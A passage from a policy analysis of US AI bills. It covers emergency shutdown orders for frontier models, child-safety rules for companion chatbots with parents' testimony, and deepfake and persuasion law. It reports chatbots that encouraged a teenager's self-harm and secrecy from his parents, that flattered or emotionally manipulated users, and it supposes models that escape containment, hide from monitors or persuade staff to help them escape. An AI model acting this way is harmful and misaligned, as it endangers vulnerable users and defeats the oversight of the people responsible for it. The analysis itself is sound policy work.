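Anthropic's draft is best on this point because a judge would have to approve any suspension. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary, who serves at the president's pleasure, could keep a model offline for up to 45 days before a court could examine the evidence. If the model brought in all of Cedar's revenue, a 45-day suspension would cost the company about $2.5 billion. Congress would receive the order within three days, but the bill requires only final orders to be published, so the public might never see a provisional one. The Kill Switch Act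 is weaker still because the secretary could reject Cedar's petition by ignoring it.

thezvi thinks officials should be able to take a model down first and argue about it later, because some AI accidents could be impossible to undo. He adds that the government already does this, as it did in June, and that a formal power open to quick challenge in court would be better. This is a good reason to pass a statute, but the FRONTIER Act's court review isn't quick. Congress could let the secretary act immediately and require a judge to review the evidence within a week. The government could then respond just as fast, and a baseless order would do much less damage.

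A secretary could get a concession from a company by privately mentioning the possibility of an emergency order. If the company gave in, no appeal procedure would protect it, because there would be no order to appeal.

### Copies beyond the switch

A shutdown order works best when a model runs only on its developer's servers, because nobody can recall published weights. An order under the FRONTIER Act would normally extend to modified versions and to later models trained largely on the original's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them. Someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights could keep using the model.

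The Kill Switch Act mainly concerns systems that companies offer through their own services. In August, Lieu said Congress needed to pass it this year because of hacks by "advanced closed-weight models", whose developers keep the weights private (*‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

Even a developer that never publishes its weights may not control every copy. During the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's lawyer told the court that the company could not turn off a model the military was running, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Calls US Government Ban on Anthropic AI ‘Troubling’*. Jones Walker says the government offered no evidence against this. The Pentagon could presumably switch off its own copy, but someone who had stolen the weights would have no reason to shut theirs down.

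An order could still stop the developer from releasing more copies or training a successor. But if a model's weights are easy to steal, better security before a theft would do more good than an order after it.

### Does "imminent" come too late?

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, and an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Under a literal reading, the secretary could therefore act as soon as that chance existed, even if the disaster might be years away. A court would probably read "imminent" more narrowly, since Congress would have put it in a section on emergencies. The sponsors could settle the question by specifying how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

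On Anthropic's draft, thezvi concludes that the Hugging Face attack "would not trigger anything", because it caused neither 50 deaths nor $1 billion in damage. This is partly wrong, because the threshold for suspending a model concerns the harm it might do, so the limited damage in July wouldn't rule out a suspension. Cimino also says the draft would require companies to report a model that breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. But to suspend the model, Commerce would have to persuade a judge that a far worse attack was imminent, which would be difficult if the company said it had already contained its agents.

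The Kill Switch Act would allow earlier action against a model that misbehaves, because Homeland Security could act once the model hid from a monitor. It would come too late for a model that could help design a pathogen but had never misbehaved, since the department would have to wait for an incident. The FRONTIER Act is better suited to the second case. Adding the Kill Switch Act's list of incidents to the FRONTIER Act's grounds for an order would let the commerce secretary act in both cases.

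## Chatbots that manipulate their users

The FRONTIER Act counts only disasters that come from a single incident, so an emergency order would rarely help with a chatbot that harms its users one conversation at a time. Members of Congress have written separate bills about these chatbots, most meant to protect children. Several sponsors have relied heavily on stories that a few families told in public.

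### The families' testimony

On 16 September 2025, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Hawley heard from three parents, a child-safety advocate and a psychologist. Hawley had invited technology companies, but none sent a representative, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025).

A Texas mother testified under the name Jane Doe. In 2023 her teenage son downloaded Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters. Apple's store rated the app for ages 12 and up. Within months he had lost 20 pounds and begun harming himself. She later found messages in which chatbots encouraged the self-harm, urged him to hide it from his parents and suggested that killing them would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. After she sued, the company forced the case into arbitration, a private process outside the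 courts, and argued that a contract her son had accepted at 15 capped its liability at $100. Doe asked for safety testing and outside certification before release, and for families to still be able to sue in open court.

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, used the same app and died by suicide at 14. She testified that one chatbot had acted as his romantic partner and that chatbots had falsely claimed to be licensed psychotherapists. When he wrote about suicide, the chatbot never told him to talk to a person. Garcia wanted companies to test their products properly, publish their internal research and verify ages so that nobody under 18 could use a chatbot.

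Matthew Raine's son Adam, who had started using ChatGPT for homework, died at 16. Raine said that over six months ChatGPT mentioned suicide to Adam 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, and discouraged him from letting his family find out. It referred Adam to a suicide hotline several times but continued the conversation when he ignored the referrals. Raine asked OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. He called parental controls the bare minimum because he didn't want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old that way either.

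All three families had sued, and the subcommittee heard only their side. The other two witnesses tried to show that the cases were part of a wider problem. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, described tests with Stanford Medicine in which researchers posed as 14-year-olds. Meta's assistant gave appropriate help in only about one in five conversations containing obvious references to suicide. In some later conversations, it brought up suicide plans unprompted. Torney recommended age checks, limits on companion chatbots for minors, mandatory testing and liability for harm. He also asked Congress to let states pass their own laws.

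Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association explained why teenagers might be especially vulnerable. Their brains respond strongly to social approval before they have developed much self-restraint, and a chatbot that agrees with everything offers constant approval. The chatbot also takes up time they would otherwise spend learning to handle disagreements with real people. He asked for frequent reminders that a chatbot isn't human, a ban on chatbots posing as psychologists, and privacy protections for minors. He acknowledged that researchers don't yet know the long-term effects.

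Two days later, Hawley demanded documents from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap about their chatbot policies (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025).

### Hearings in the House

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's oversight subcommittee held its own hearing on chatbots on 18 November 2025. Much of the testimony concerned privacy. Jennifer King of Stanford pointed out in her written testimony, *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users* (2025), that the federal health privacy law covers tools made for healthcare but not general-purpose chatbots, even though people increasingly ask chatbots for mental health support. Scripps News reported that John Torous, a psychiatrist, wanted companies to get explicit consent before training models on such conversations. King also opposed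 training models on users' data by default.

Data privacy rules could make some manipulation harder without anyone having to define manipulation. Garcia told senators that chatbots' memory lets companies build psychological profiles of children, and a company that knows what a user fears or longs for could use that knowledge to keep them talking.

On 2 December, another Energy and Commerce subcommittee considered a group of child-safety bills at a hearing that Hendrix transcribed. The following year, the House combined many such proposals into the KIDS Act.

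### What the GUARD Act would do

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act six weeks after the parents testified. The latest text, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), would ban companies from giving minors access to AI companions. The Judiciary Committee reported the bill on 11 May 2026.

Under the bill, a chatbot counts as a companion if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user and meets one of two further tests. The first is that it persistently expresses affection or attachment, or engages with the user's "emotional disclosures". The second is that it has a lasting persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. The bill excludes chatbots limited to a narrow purpose, such as answering questions about a store's deliveries. It has no threshold for revenue or computing power, so a two-person startup would have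 the same duties as OpenAI.

Character.AI's characters clearly fit this definition. ChatGPT is a harder case, because one user may ask it only about algebra while another treats it as a closest friend, as Raine said his son did. The bill applies the label to a whole chatbot rather than to individual conversations, so OpenAI might have to verify every user's age, stop ChatGPT from forming emotional bonds with anyone, or offer a restricted version to people who had not proved they were adults. The text doesn't make clear whether offering a restricted version would be enough.

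A company offering a companion would have to require user accounts and verify that each user is an adult. Acceptable evidence includes a government ID, or age information that a bank, app store or device's operating system has already checked. Asking for a birth date would not be enough. The law would take effect 180 days after enactment, and companies would then have to freeze all existing companion accounts until their owners proved their age. Companies would have to repeat the checks periodically.

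Other rules would cover every publicly available chatbot and protect adults too. A chatbot would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is an AI system. It could not claim to be human when asked, or present itself as a licensed therapist, doctor, lawyer or other professional. It would also have to remind users at regular intervals that it doesn't provide professional services.

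The bill would create two criminal offenses for companies that knowingly or recklessly make certain chatbots available. One covers chatbots that engage minors in sexually explicit conduct or show them explicit material. The other covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to kill or injure themselves or commit violence. Each offense would carry a fine of up to $250,000 but no prison term.

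Breaking the rules on age checks, disclosure or minors' access could also bring a civil penalty of up to $250,000 per violation. If a court counted each minor as a separate violation, a company that let in 1,000 minors would face up to $250 million. Only the US attorney general could seek these penalties. State attorneys general could ask a court to stop a violation, but families could not sue under the bill.

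### How the committee narrowed it

The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026, after adopting an amendment that narrowed the bill and raised its fines. Several of the parents were in the room. Hawley told Fox News that the industry had lobbied hard against the bill at the last minute.

The original text would have required age checks for every general-purpose chatbot, while the new text requires them only for companion chatbots. The original would also have punished companies for offering a chatbot that posed a risk of soliciting sexual conduct from minors. Under the new text, the chatbot must actually engage in the prohibited behavior. The new text also raises the maximum fine, which was $100,000 in the original.

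Other changes weakened the bill's protections against manipulation. The amendment removed a requirement that chatbots tell users every 30 minutes that they aren't human, although Prinstein had asked for frequent reminders. It also narrowed the offense on self-harm and violence so that it protects only minors. The original would have covered a chatbot that "encourages, promotes, or coerces" suicide by anyone, including Raine's hypothetical 20-year-old. The new verbs, "solicits, induces, or coerces", are also narrower, so a company could argue that its chatbot had validated a teenager's suicidal thoughts without inducing him to act on them.

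Sen. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, voted for the bill despite concerns about the security of age-verification data, and Cruz wanted further revisions, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Reps. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a House version on the day of the committee vote. Neither version is law. Both chambers considered bills on minors online in 2026, but Congress enacted none, according to the National Law Review's *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online* (2026).

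### Parental controls, warnings and lawsuits

The other main bills differ from the GUARD Act mostly in whom they rely on to protect the user.

| Bill | Method | Whom it mainly protects | Furthest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Ban companions for minors; require disclosure by all chatbots | Minors, with some rules for everyone | Senate Judiciary approved it 22–0, April 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act | Give parents control of their children's accounts | Minors | Senate Commerce approved it by voice vote, August 2026 |
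| Youth AI Privacy Act | Limit manipulative design, advertising and use of data | Minors | Senate Commerce approved it by voice vote, August 2026 |
| SAFE BOTs Act | Require disclosure and advice to take breaks | Minors | The House passed it within the KIDS Act, June 2026 |
| AWARE Act | Teach safe use of chatbots | Minors and the adults around them | The House passed it within the KIDS Act, June 2026 |
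| CHAT Act | Require age checks and a parent's consent | Minors | Introduced September 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act | Let injured people sue | Anyone harmed | Introduced September 2025 |

Sen. Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced the CHAT Act, which would link a minor's AI companion account to a parent's account. In July 2026 he and Sen. Andy Kim introduced another bill, which would also stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

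Cruz and Schatz wrote the CHATBOT Act, which relies on family accounts managed by parents. It later incorporated ideas from a bill by Sens. John Curtis and Adam Schiff, according to Curtis's office. Parental controls would let a family keep a chatbot that helps with homework and turn off features that worry them. But the controls work only if parents know what their children are using, and Torney told senators that just 37% of parents knew their children used AI. Doe had already set parental controls and screen-time limits, but they did not protect her son.

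Sen. Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would regulate chatbot design more directly. It would limit manipulative features, ban advertising to minors through chatbots and restrict the use of minors' data for training. The Senate Commerce Committee removed a provision that would have let individuals sue, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that supports the bill. At the same session, the committee approved a bill on AI toys, which Prinstein had warned about (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*).

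The SAFE BOTs and AWARE Acts have advanced furthest, as the House passed both as part of the KIDS Act on 29 June, by 267 to 117. The version of the KIDS Act that a House committee approved in March would require chatbots to tell minors that they are AI and advise a break after three hours, and would bar them from posing as licensed professionals, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026). The AWARE Act is mainly about education.

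A break reminder is a weak safeguard against a companion chatbot designed to make users feel that leaving is a betrayal. The package will also be hard to pass in the Senate because of a dispute over social media. Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, called the House's online safety provisions "toothless", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills*. Senators want platforms to have a legal duty of care toward children.

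### Suing over a defective chatbot

Sen. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, announced the AI LEAD Act at the September hearing and introduced it with Hawley later that month. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court. Durbin, a former trial lawyer, argued that companies would change their behavior once that behavior became expensive.

In a typical product case, the family would argue that the company could have used a safer design or should have warned them of a danger it knew about. Raine made the first kind of argument when he testified that ChatGPT shut down conversations on some politically sensitive topics and could have done the same with self-harm. If a jury agreed that such a safeguard was practical, the company would have trouble claiming that there was nothing it could have done.

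The family would still have to show that the defect caused the harm. This is often hard in a suicide case, because a company can point to depression, trouble at school or something else in the teenager's life. Long chat records would help, but Garcia testified that Character.AI had refused to let her see her son's last messages, calling them trade secrets.

Some families are already suing under existing state law, and the companies argue that a chatbot is a service rather than a product. The AI LEAD Act would settle that question in the families' favor. It would also protect adults, and courts could apply it to forms of manipulation that Congress hadn't thought of. The disadvantage is that a lawsuit usually begins after someone has been hurt.

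### What counts as manipulation

The GUARD Act warns in its findings that AI companions can "manipulate emotions", but none of its operative rules use the word "manipulate". The bill would ban AI companions for minors altogether, so for them it doesn't need to define when affection becomes emotional pressure or when encouragement becomes flattery.

Adults would get much less protection. Suppose a 70-year-old widower talks to a companion chatbot every evening, and whenever he tries to stop, it tells him it will be lonely without him. The GUARD Act would allow this as long as the chatbot disclosed at the start that it was an AI system. It would also allow the chatbot to praise everything he said or introduce sexual topics. None of the chatbot bills that have passed a committee appears to focus on emotional pressure on adults. The widower might have a case under the AI LEAD Act if he could prove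 a real injury, but losing an hour of sleep every night probably wouldn't be enough.

Consumer protection law already bans unfair and deceptive practices, which could cover some of these tactics. The eight states suing OpenAI rely on such laws, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults. The duty to users in Warner's draft AI AGENT Act comes closer to a general rule, but he wrote it for software that acts on someone's behalf. The chatbot bills also contain little about political persuasion, which the next section covers.

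A New York law signed in October, which takes effect on 1 January, tries to define manipulation in detail. It lists a dozen features that a companion chatbot may not use with minors, including flattery, encouraging secrecy and claiming to have feelings, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, an AP report published by Boston 25 News. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, noted that several categories are broad or undefined, which could make the law hard to enforce. Telling a 12-year-old "great question" is flattery, for instance, but few people would want the state attorney general to act on it.

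A law against specific manipulative tactics would leave minors with safer companion chatbots, but only if officials could tell friendliness from flattery in millions of conversations. The GUARD Act would avoid this problem by banning companion chatbots for minors altogether.

### What researchers have found

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a 2025 study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. The chatbots replied to roughly two in five with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty or hinted at something they would miss.

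The researchers then tested similar messages on 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones increased engagement after people said goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made some people more likely to say they would quit the app, so manipulation may lose a company customers in the long run. One app in the study, made for mental wellness, used none of the tactics, which suggests that a companion can work without them.

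In another 2025 study, Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. Companies that train models on users' ratings therefore have a commercial reason to make those models flatter people.

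The effects of months of use are less clear. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025. The heaviest daily users were lonelier, more dependent on it and less social with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it.

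All three studies tested adults, while most of the bills would protect minors. The evidence on minors comes largely from surveys, test accounts and individual cases. Torney's claim that three in four teenagers have used AI companions is based on a survey of 1,060 teenagers, 72% of whom had done so at least once. That figure indicates how many children might be exposed to harm, but doesn't measure how many have been harmed. His tests showed that a chatbot could respond dangerously to a child, but researchers wrote the prompts, so the tests can't show how often real children get such answers.

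In October 2025, OpenAI reported that more than a million ChatGPT users a week sent messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to The Western Journal's *Congress Moves to Protect Children from the Dangers of AI Chatbots*, which relayed a report in The Guardian. Even if ChatGPT responded badly to only one in 1,000 of those users, that would be over 1,000 people a week. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the distress.

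The evidence for rules against specific tactics is therefore fairly good, at least for adults. The argument for banning all companions for minors depends more on precaution. The families' cases suggest that the harm can be terrible, and it would be unethical to test a potentially dangerous companion on suicidal children.

### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

Character.AI has argued that the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech, protects chatbot messages. Garcia testified that the judge in her case had rejected the argument so far. Blumenthal told the hearing that free expression was no defense because a chatbot is a service sold for profit. That reasoning is too broad, because newspapers and films are also sold for profit and the First Amendment protects them.

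Prinstein offered a better reply. He wanted rules on functions that keep children engaged or make them think they are talking to a human, rather than on content. This distinction works well for notifications or a feature that hides the exit button, but less well for a chatbot that begs a user to stay, because its manipulative function consists entirely of words.

In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages. But in 2011 it struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, because children also have a right to receive most kinds of speech. The GUARD Act's rules on sexual material are therefore more likely to survive a court challenge than its ban on companions, which would also stop a 17-year-old from having an innocent conversation with a fictional character. The committee's amendment added a clause that would keep the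 rest of the law in force if a court struck down one part.

### Privacy and the breadth of the ban

The GUARD Act would require adults to prove their age so that minors can be kept off companion chatbots. Someone who now talks anonymously to a companion chatbot about an illness or an abusive marriage would need an account and an age check. The Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, opposed the bill partly because of the risks of collecting IDs on a large scale.

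The sponsors' answer is that the bill would let companies collect only the data they need, require them to encrypt it in transit, and bar them from selling it or keeping it longer than necessary. A person could also rely on an age check that their bank or phone had already done. One clause needs fixing because it bars companies from sharing the data with "any other entity", while another lets them hire outside firms to verify ages. Read literally, the bill would let a company hire such a firm but not send it a customer's documents.

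The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepts that the revised bill is narrower but still considers important definitions unclear, according to The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots* (2026). The group's concern is justified for general-purpose assistants, because a company that can't tell whether its chatbot counts as a companion would be safest checking everyone's age or blocking all minors, which is close to what the original bill would have required.

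Blumenthal answers calls for a lighter approach by saying that companies have had their chance to regulate themselves. "I'm done with 'trust us'", he said at the April session, according to his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*. This is a good argument for binding rules, but not for a vague definition in them. Congress could specify that a general-purpose assistant complies if it turns off relationship features for anyone who hasn't proved they are an adult.

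### Would minors lose useful help?

Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that age verification and blanket bans repeat mistakes from social media regulation and cut children off from beneficial tools. Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

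In a 2025 survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21, published in *JAMA Network Open*, about 13% had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and 93% of those users found it at least somewhat helpful. Advice can feel helpful without making someone better, especially when chatbots tend to tell people what they want to hear. But a teenager who can't afford a therapist or is afraid to talk to his parents may have few alternatives.

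Moore's office replied that young people are relying too much on chatbots for connection, which hinders their development. Prinstein had a similar concern, that they lose practice with real people. Both concerns apply more to a teenager who talks to a companion chatbot for hours every day than to one who asks for advice on a bad night.

The GUARD Act would allow minors to use chatbots that aren't companions, but its definition of a companion includes "emotional disclosures", so companies might train other chatbots to avoid personal problems altogether. The bill doesn't require a chatbot to direct a suicidal user to a crisis line or a trusted adult. Adding that requirement, and clarifying that meeting it doesn't make a chatbot a companion, would reduce the risk that a child in distress gets only a refusal.

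## Deepfakes, undisclosed AI and mass persuasion

At the May 2023 hearing, Altman told senators that one of his greatest worries was "interactive disinformation", in which an AI system tries to persuade one person at a time. A chatbot can find out what a particular voter cares about and answer each objection, whereas a television ad makes the same case to everyone. Congress has instead mostly written bills about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos of real people. A few bills would also require labels on AI-made content.

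Deepfakes are easier to legislate against than persuasion by chatbots, because a fake video has an identifiable victim and a court can check whether the event happened. A chatbot may talk someone out of voting for a candidate without saying anything false.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress has enacted one major law on deepfakes, which deals with sexual images rather than political ones. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images online, whether real or forged. A forgery counts only if a reasonable person couldn't tell it from a real image.

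If a forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that:

- the person didn't consent to its publication;
- the person hadn't voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
- the content isn't a matter of public concern;
- the publisher meant to cause harm, or did cause it.

If the forgery shows a minor, prosecutors must instead prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime if the purpose is to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause distress. The Act does not criminalize making a forgery and keeping it private.

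Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images, including fakes, published without consent. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies they know about, but a victim might have to file again for a cropped version. Although the Act doesn't require it, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has asked platforms to use digital fingerprints to stop removed images from reappearing, according to Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*.

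The removal rules cover sites and apps that mainly host users' content or that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. Email and broadband providers are exempt. A company that only offers an image generator probably falls outside the rules, even if its customers use it to forge such images.

The FTC enforces the removal duty and can seek up to $53,088 per violation. It announced in May that enforcement had begun (FTC, 2026) and published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026) in September. It does not appear to have announced a lawsuit or fine under the rules so far.

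The Act gives platforms a reason to remove too much, because they risk a fine for leaving an image up but are protected from liability if they take down lawful material in good faith. It also provides no procedure for the person who posted the image to object. Someone could exploit this by falsely reporting an embarrassing but lawful picture as nonconsensual.

### Four other bills

| Bill | Conduct covered | Remedy | Latest confirmed action |
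|---|---|---|---|
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Knowingly distributing deceptive AI-made images, audio or video of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money | The candidate can sue for damages and a court order | Reintroduced in the Senate in March 2025; a Senate committee approved an earlier version in May 2024 |
| AI Labeling Act | Offering AI systems whose output, including chatbot conversations, carries no clear notice that it comes from AI | FTC enforcement | Introduced in July 2023; that version lapsed in January 2025 |
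| NO FAKES Act | Making or sharing a realistic digital replica of someone's voice or appearance without permission | The person or their heirs can sue; platforms must remove replicas after notice | Reintroduced in both chambers in April 2025 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Sharing a sexually explicit forgery, or making one in order to share it, without consent | The victim can sue for at least $150,000 | Passed by the Senate without objection in January 2026 and sent to the House |

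The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not do. Federal law already allows some lawsuits over real intimate images, and the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* notes that members of Congress have introduced several bills to extend that right to images made with AI.

The election bill, from Klobuchar, Hawley and others, would cover cases like the January 2024 robocall that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. It exempts satire and parody. Its weakness is that a fake released the night before an election could reach millions of voters before a judge reviews the complaint.

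The NO FAKES Act would protect anyone's voice and appearance, including those of political candidates. Much of its support comes from the music and film industries. It has exceptions for news, documentaries and satire.

Only the AI Labeling Act covers ordinary conversation with a chatbot, and it would regulate disclosure rather than what the chatbot says. All four bills would let a campaign use a clearly labeled chatbot to argue with a million voters, as long as it didn't impersonate anyone.

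### How well chatbots persuade

Altman's fear was largely speculative in 2023, but researchers have since tested it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading AI models with several groups of human persuaders. Their preprint, which first appeared in June as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

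In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale. They then exchanged messages with a person or an AI model, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the changes with those of people who had chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

The AI models moved people about 13 points. Randomly chosen online workers moved people 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, the best performers in a persuasion tournament 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them returned for a second experiment after about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI. They then reached 9.7 points, the best human result.

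Speed and volume seem to explain most of the difference. The AI models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human speed and length, the models did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the models' checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

The false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as the accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. This undermines the common hope that voters will see through bad arguments on their own.

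In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

The researchers contacted participants again in September, a median of ten months after the political conversations in the first two experiments and five months after those in the third. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

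The setting also favored persuasion. Participants were paid and had agreed to talk, whereas a voter who gets an unwanted message can ignore it. All the conversations were in text and between strangers, so a trusted friend or a face-to-face canvasser might compare better with the AI in persuasiveness. Participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or a machine.

### Reasons to expect smaller effects

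In an earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Yale researchers Chen, Kalla and colleagues tested two Claude models on more than 10,000 people. The chatbots were about as persuasive as videos and campaign ads on the same issues.

The researchers also estimated that, including the cost of getting voters' attention, a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. But campaigns would find it much harder to get huge numbers of voters to talk to a chatbot than to show them an ad.

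The models in that study are now old. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment from August 2025, in which every model tested was more persuasive about immigration than a short video of a human advocate.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that discussing a topic with a model made people 3.5 percentage points more likely to end up on the model's side of the issue. For comparison, the paper cites research in which campaign ads changed vote choice by 0.7 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Hackenburg's 13-point figure is much larger than 3.5, but it measures something different.

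Together, the studies suggest that a chatbot can persuade people who talk to it, but that most campaigns will struggle to get people to do so. AI developers already have hundreds of millions of weekly chatbot users, so a company that tilted its chatbot's answers toward one party would pay almost nothing to reach an audience. The studies contain no evidence that any company has done this deliberately, but neither the election bill nor the NO FAKES Act would cover it.

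### Would a label help?

Telling people they are talking to a machine may not make them harder to persuade, though they have good reasons to want to know. In one of the Yale experiments, half of the chatbots said they were human and half said they were AI. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the two versions persuaded people, either immediately or five weeks later.

Warning people beforehand seems to work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes two American experiments with about 3,200 participants, some of whom received a warning before talking to a model instructed to change their minds. The warnings cut the persuasive effect by nearly half.

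Congress could require a warning whenever someone sets up a chatbot to change users' political views. An honest campaign would probably comply, but a foreign intelligence service would not. Voters might also soon ignore a warning they saw every day, as many people ignore cookie notices.

### What the frontier bills leave out

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor S. 2938 mentions persuasion or elections. This omission has large consequences in the FRONTIER Act because its safety plans, outside assessments and emergency orders all depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. The House text limits that definition to certain routes to mass casualties or huge property losses, so it would not cover an AI system that swung a presidential election by persuading voters.

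The Act's core duties therefore do not cover mass persuasion, with two narrow exceptions. One is a fraud of more than $1 billion, which could count as theft. The other is a model that persuades an employee to help it escape, if the escape threatens a large enough disaster.

S. 2938 leaves more room to address mass persuasion. The Energy Department would study the risk that a foreign adversary turns a model into a weapon, which could include using it for an influence campaign against American voters. The bill's list of incidents also includes the erosion of civil liberties, but the text joins civil liberties to competition and labor markets with "and", so a strict reader could require harm to all three. The rule on scheming covers only deception of a model's designers or operators, so it wouldn't apply to a chatbot that lies to voters because its operator told it to.

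Warner's Secure AI Development Act may be the most flexible of the three. It covers abilities that pose a serious risk to national security, so its risk board could decide that persuasion is one of them.

### Should they cover persuasion?

The best reason for these bills to include persuasion is that voters can't easily protect themselves from it. If people can't tell true claims from false ones in a fast conversation, accuracy depends mostly on the companies that build and run the models. Persuasion is also easier to test than many of the dangers in the bills, because researchers can randomly assign people to talk to a model and measure the effect.

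Voluntary testing has not filled the gap. OpenAI once rated its o1 model a "medium" risk for persuasion. Chen and colleagues point out that the rating relied mainly on how persuasive people thought the model's messages were, which is a poor guide to whether the messages change minds. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks that its safety framework tracks.

One argument against treating persuasion as a catastrophic risk is that its effects fade, unlike a catastrophe measured in deaths. There is also no obvious threshold for when a model becomes too persuasive. A model that persuades a million people to get vaccinated has the same ability as one that persuades them not to, and a regulator who treats only the second as dangerous is judging the message. Giving a commerce secretary whom the president can fire the power to suspend a model for being too persuasive about politics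 would invite abuse.

The First Amendment would probably prevent this anyway. Political speech gets the strongest protection, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement doesn't lose protection merely because it is false. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI content about elections, and he later struck it down. The federal election bill is narrower in some ways, because only the candidate could sue, but opponents would challenge it on similar grounds. Laws against sexual forgeries are less vulnerable to such challenges, since they protect a private person's dignity and the TAKE IT DOWN Act exempts matters of public concern.

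Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's own output counts as protected speech. Even if it doesn't, a broad ban on political persuasion by chatbots would infringe the right of campaigns to speak through them and the right of voters to hear that speech.

Congress has more freedom to gather information than to restrict speech. The Energy Department could run persuasion experiments under S. 2938, and the FRONTIER Act could require developers to publish the results of a standard persuasion test in each model card. The publication requirement would carry some legal risk, because in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A persuasion test would be easier to defend if it reported only how far a model moved people's opinions and how many of its claims were false, without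 asking the company to decide which opinions were harmful.

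## Federal preemption and the competing priorities of lawmakers

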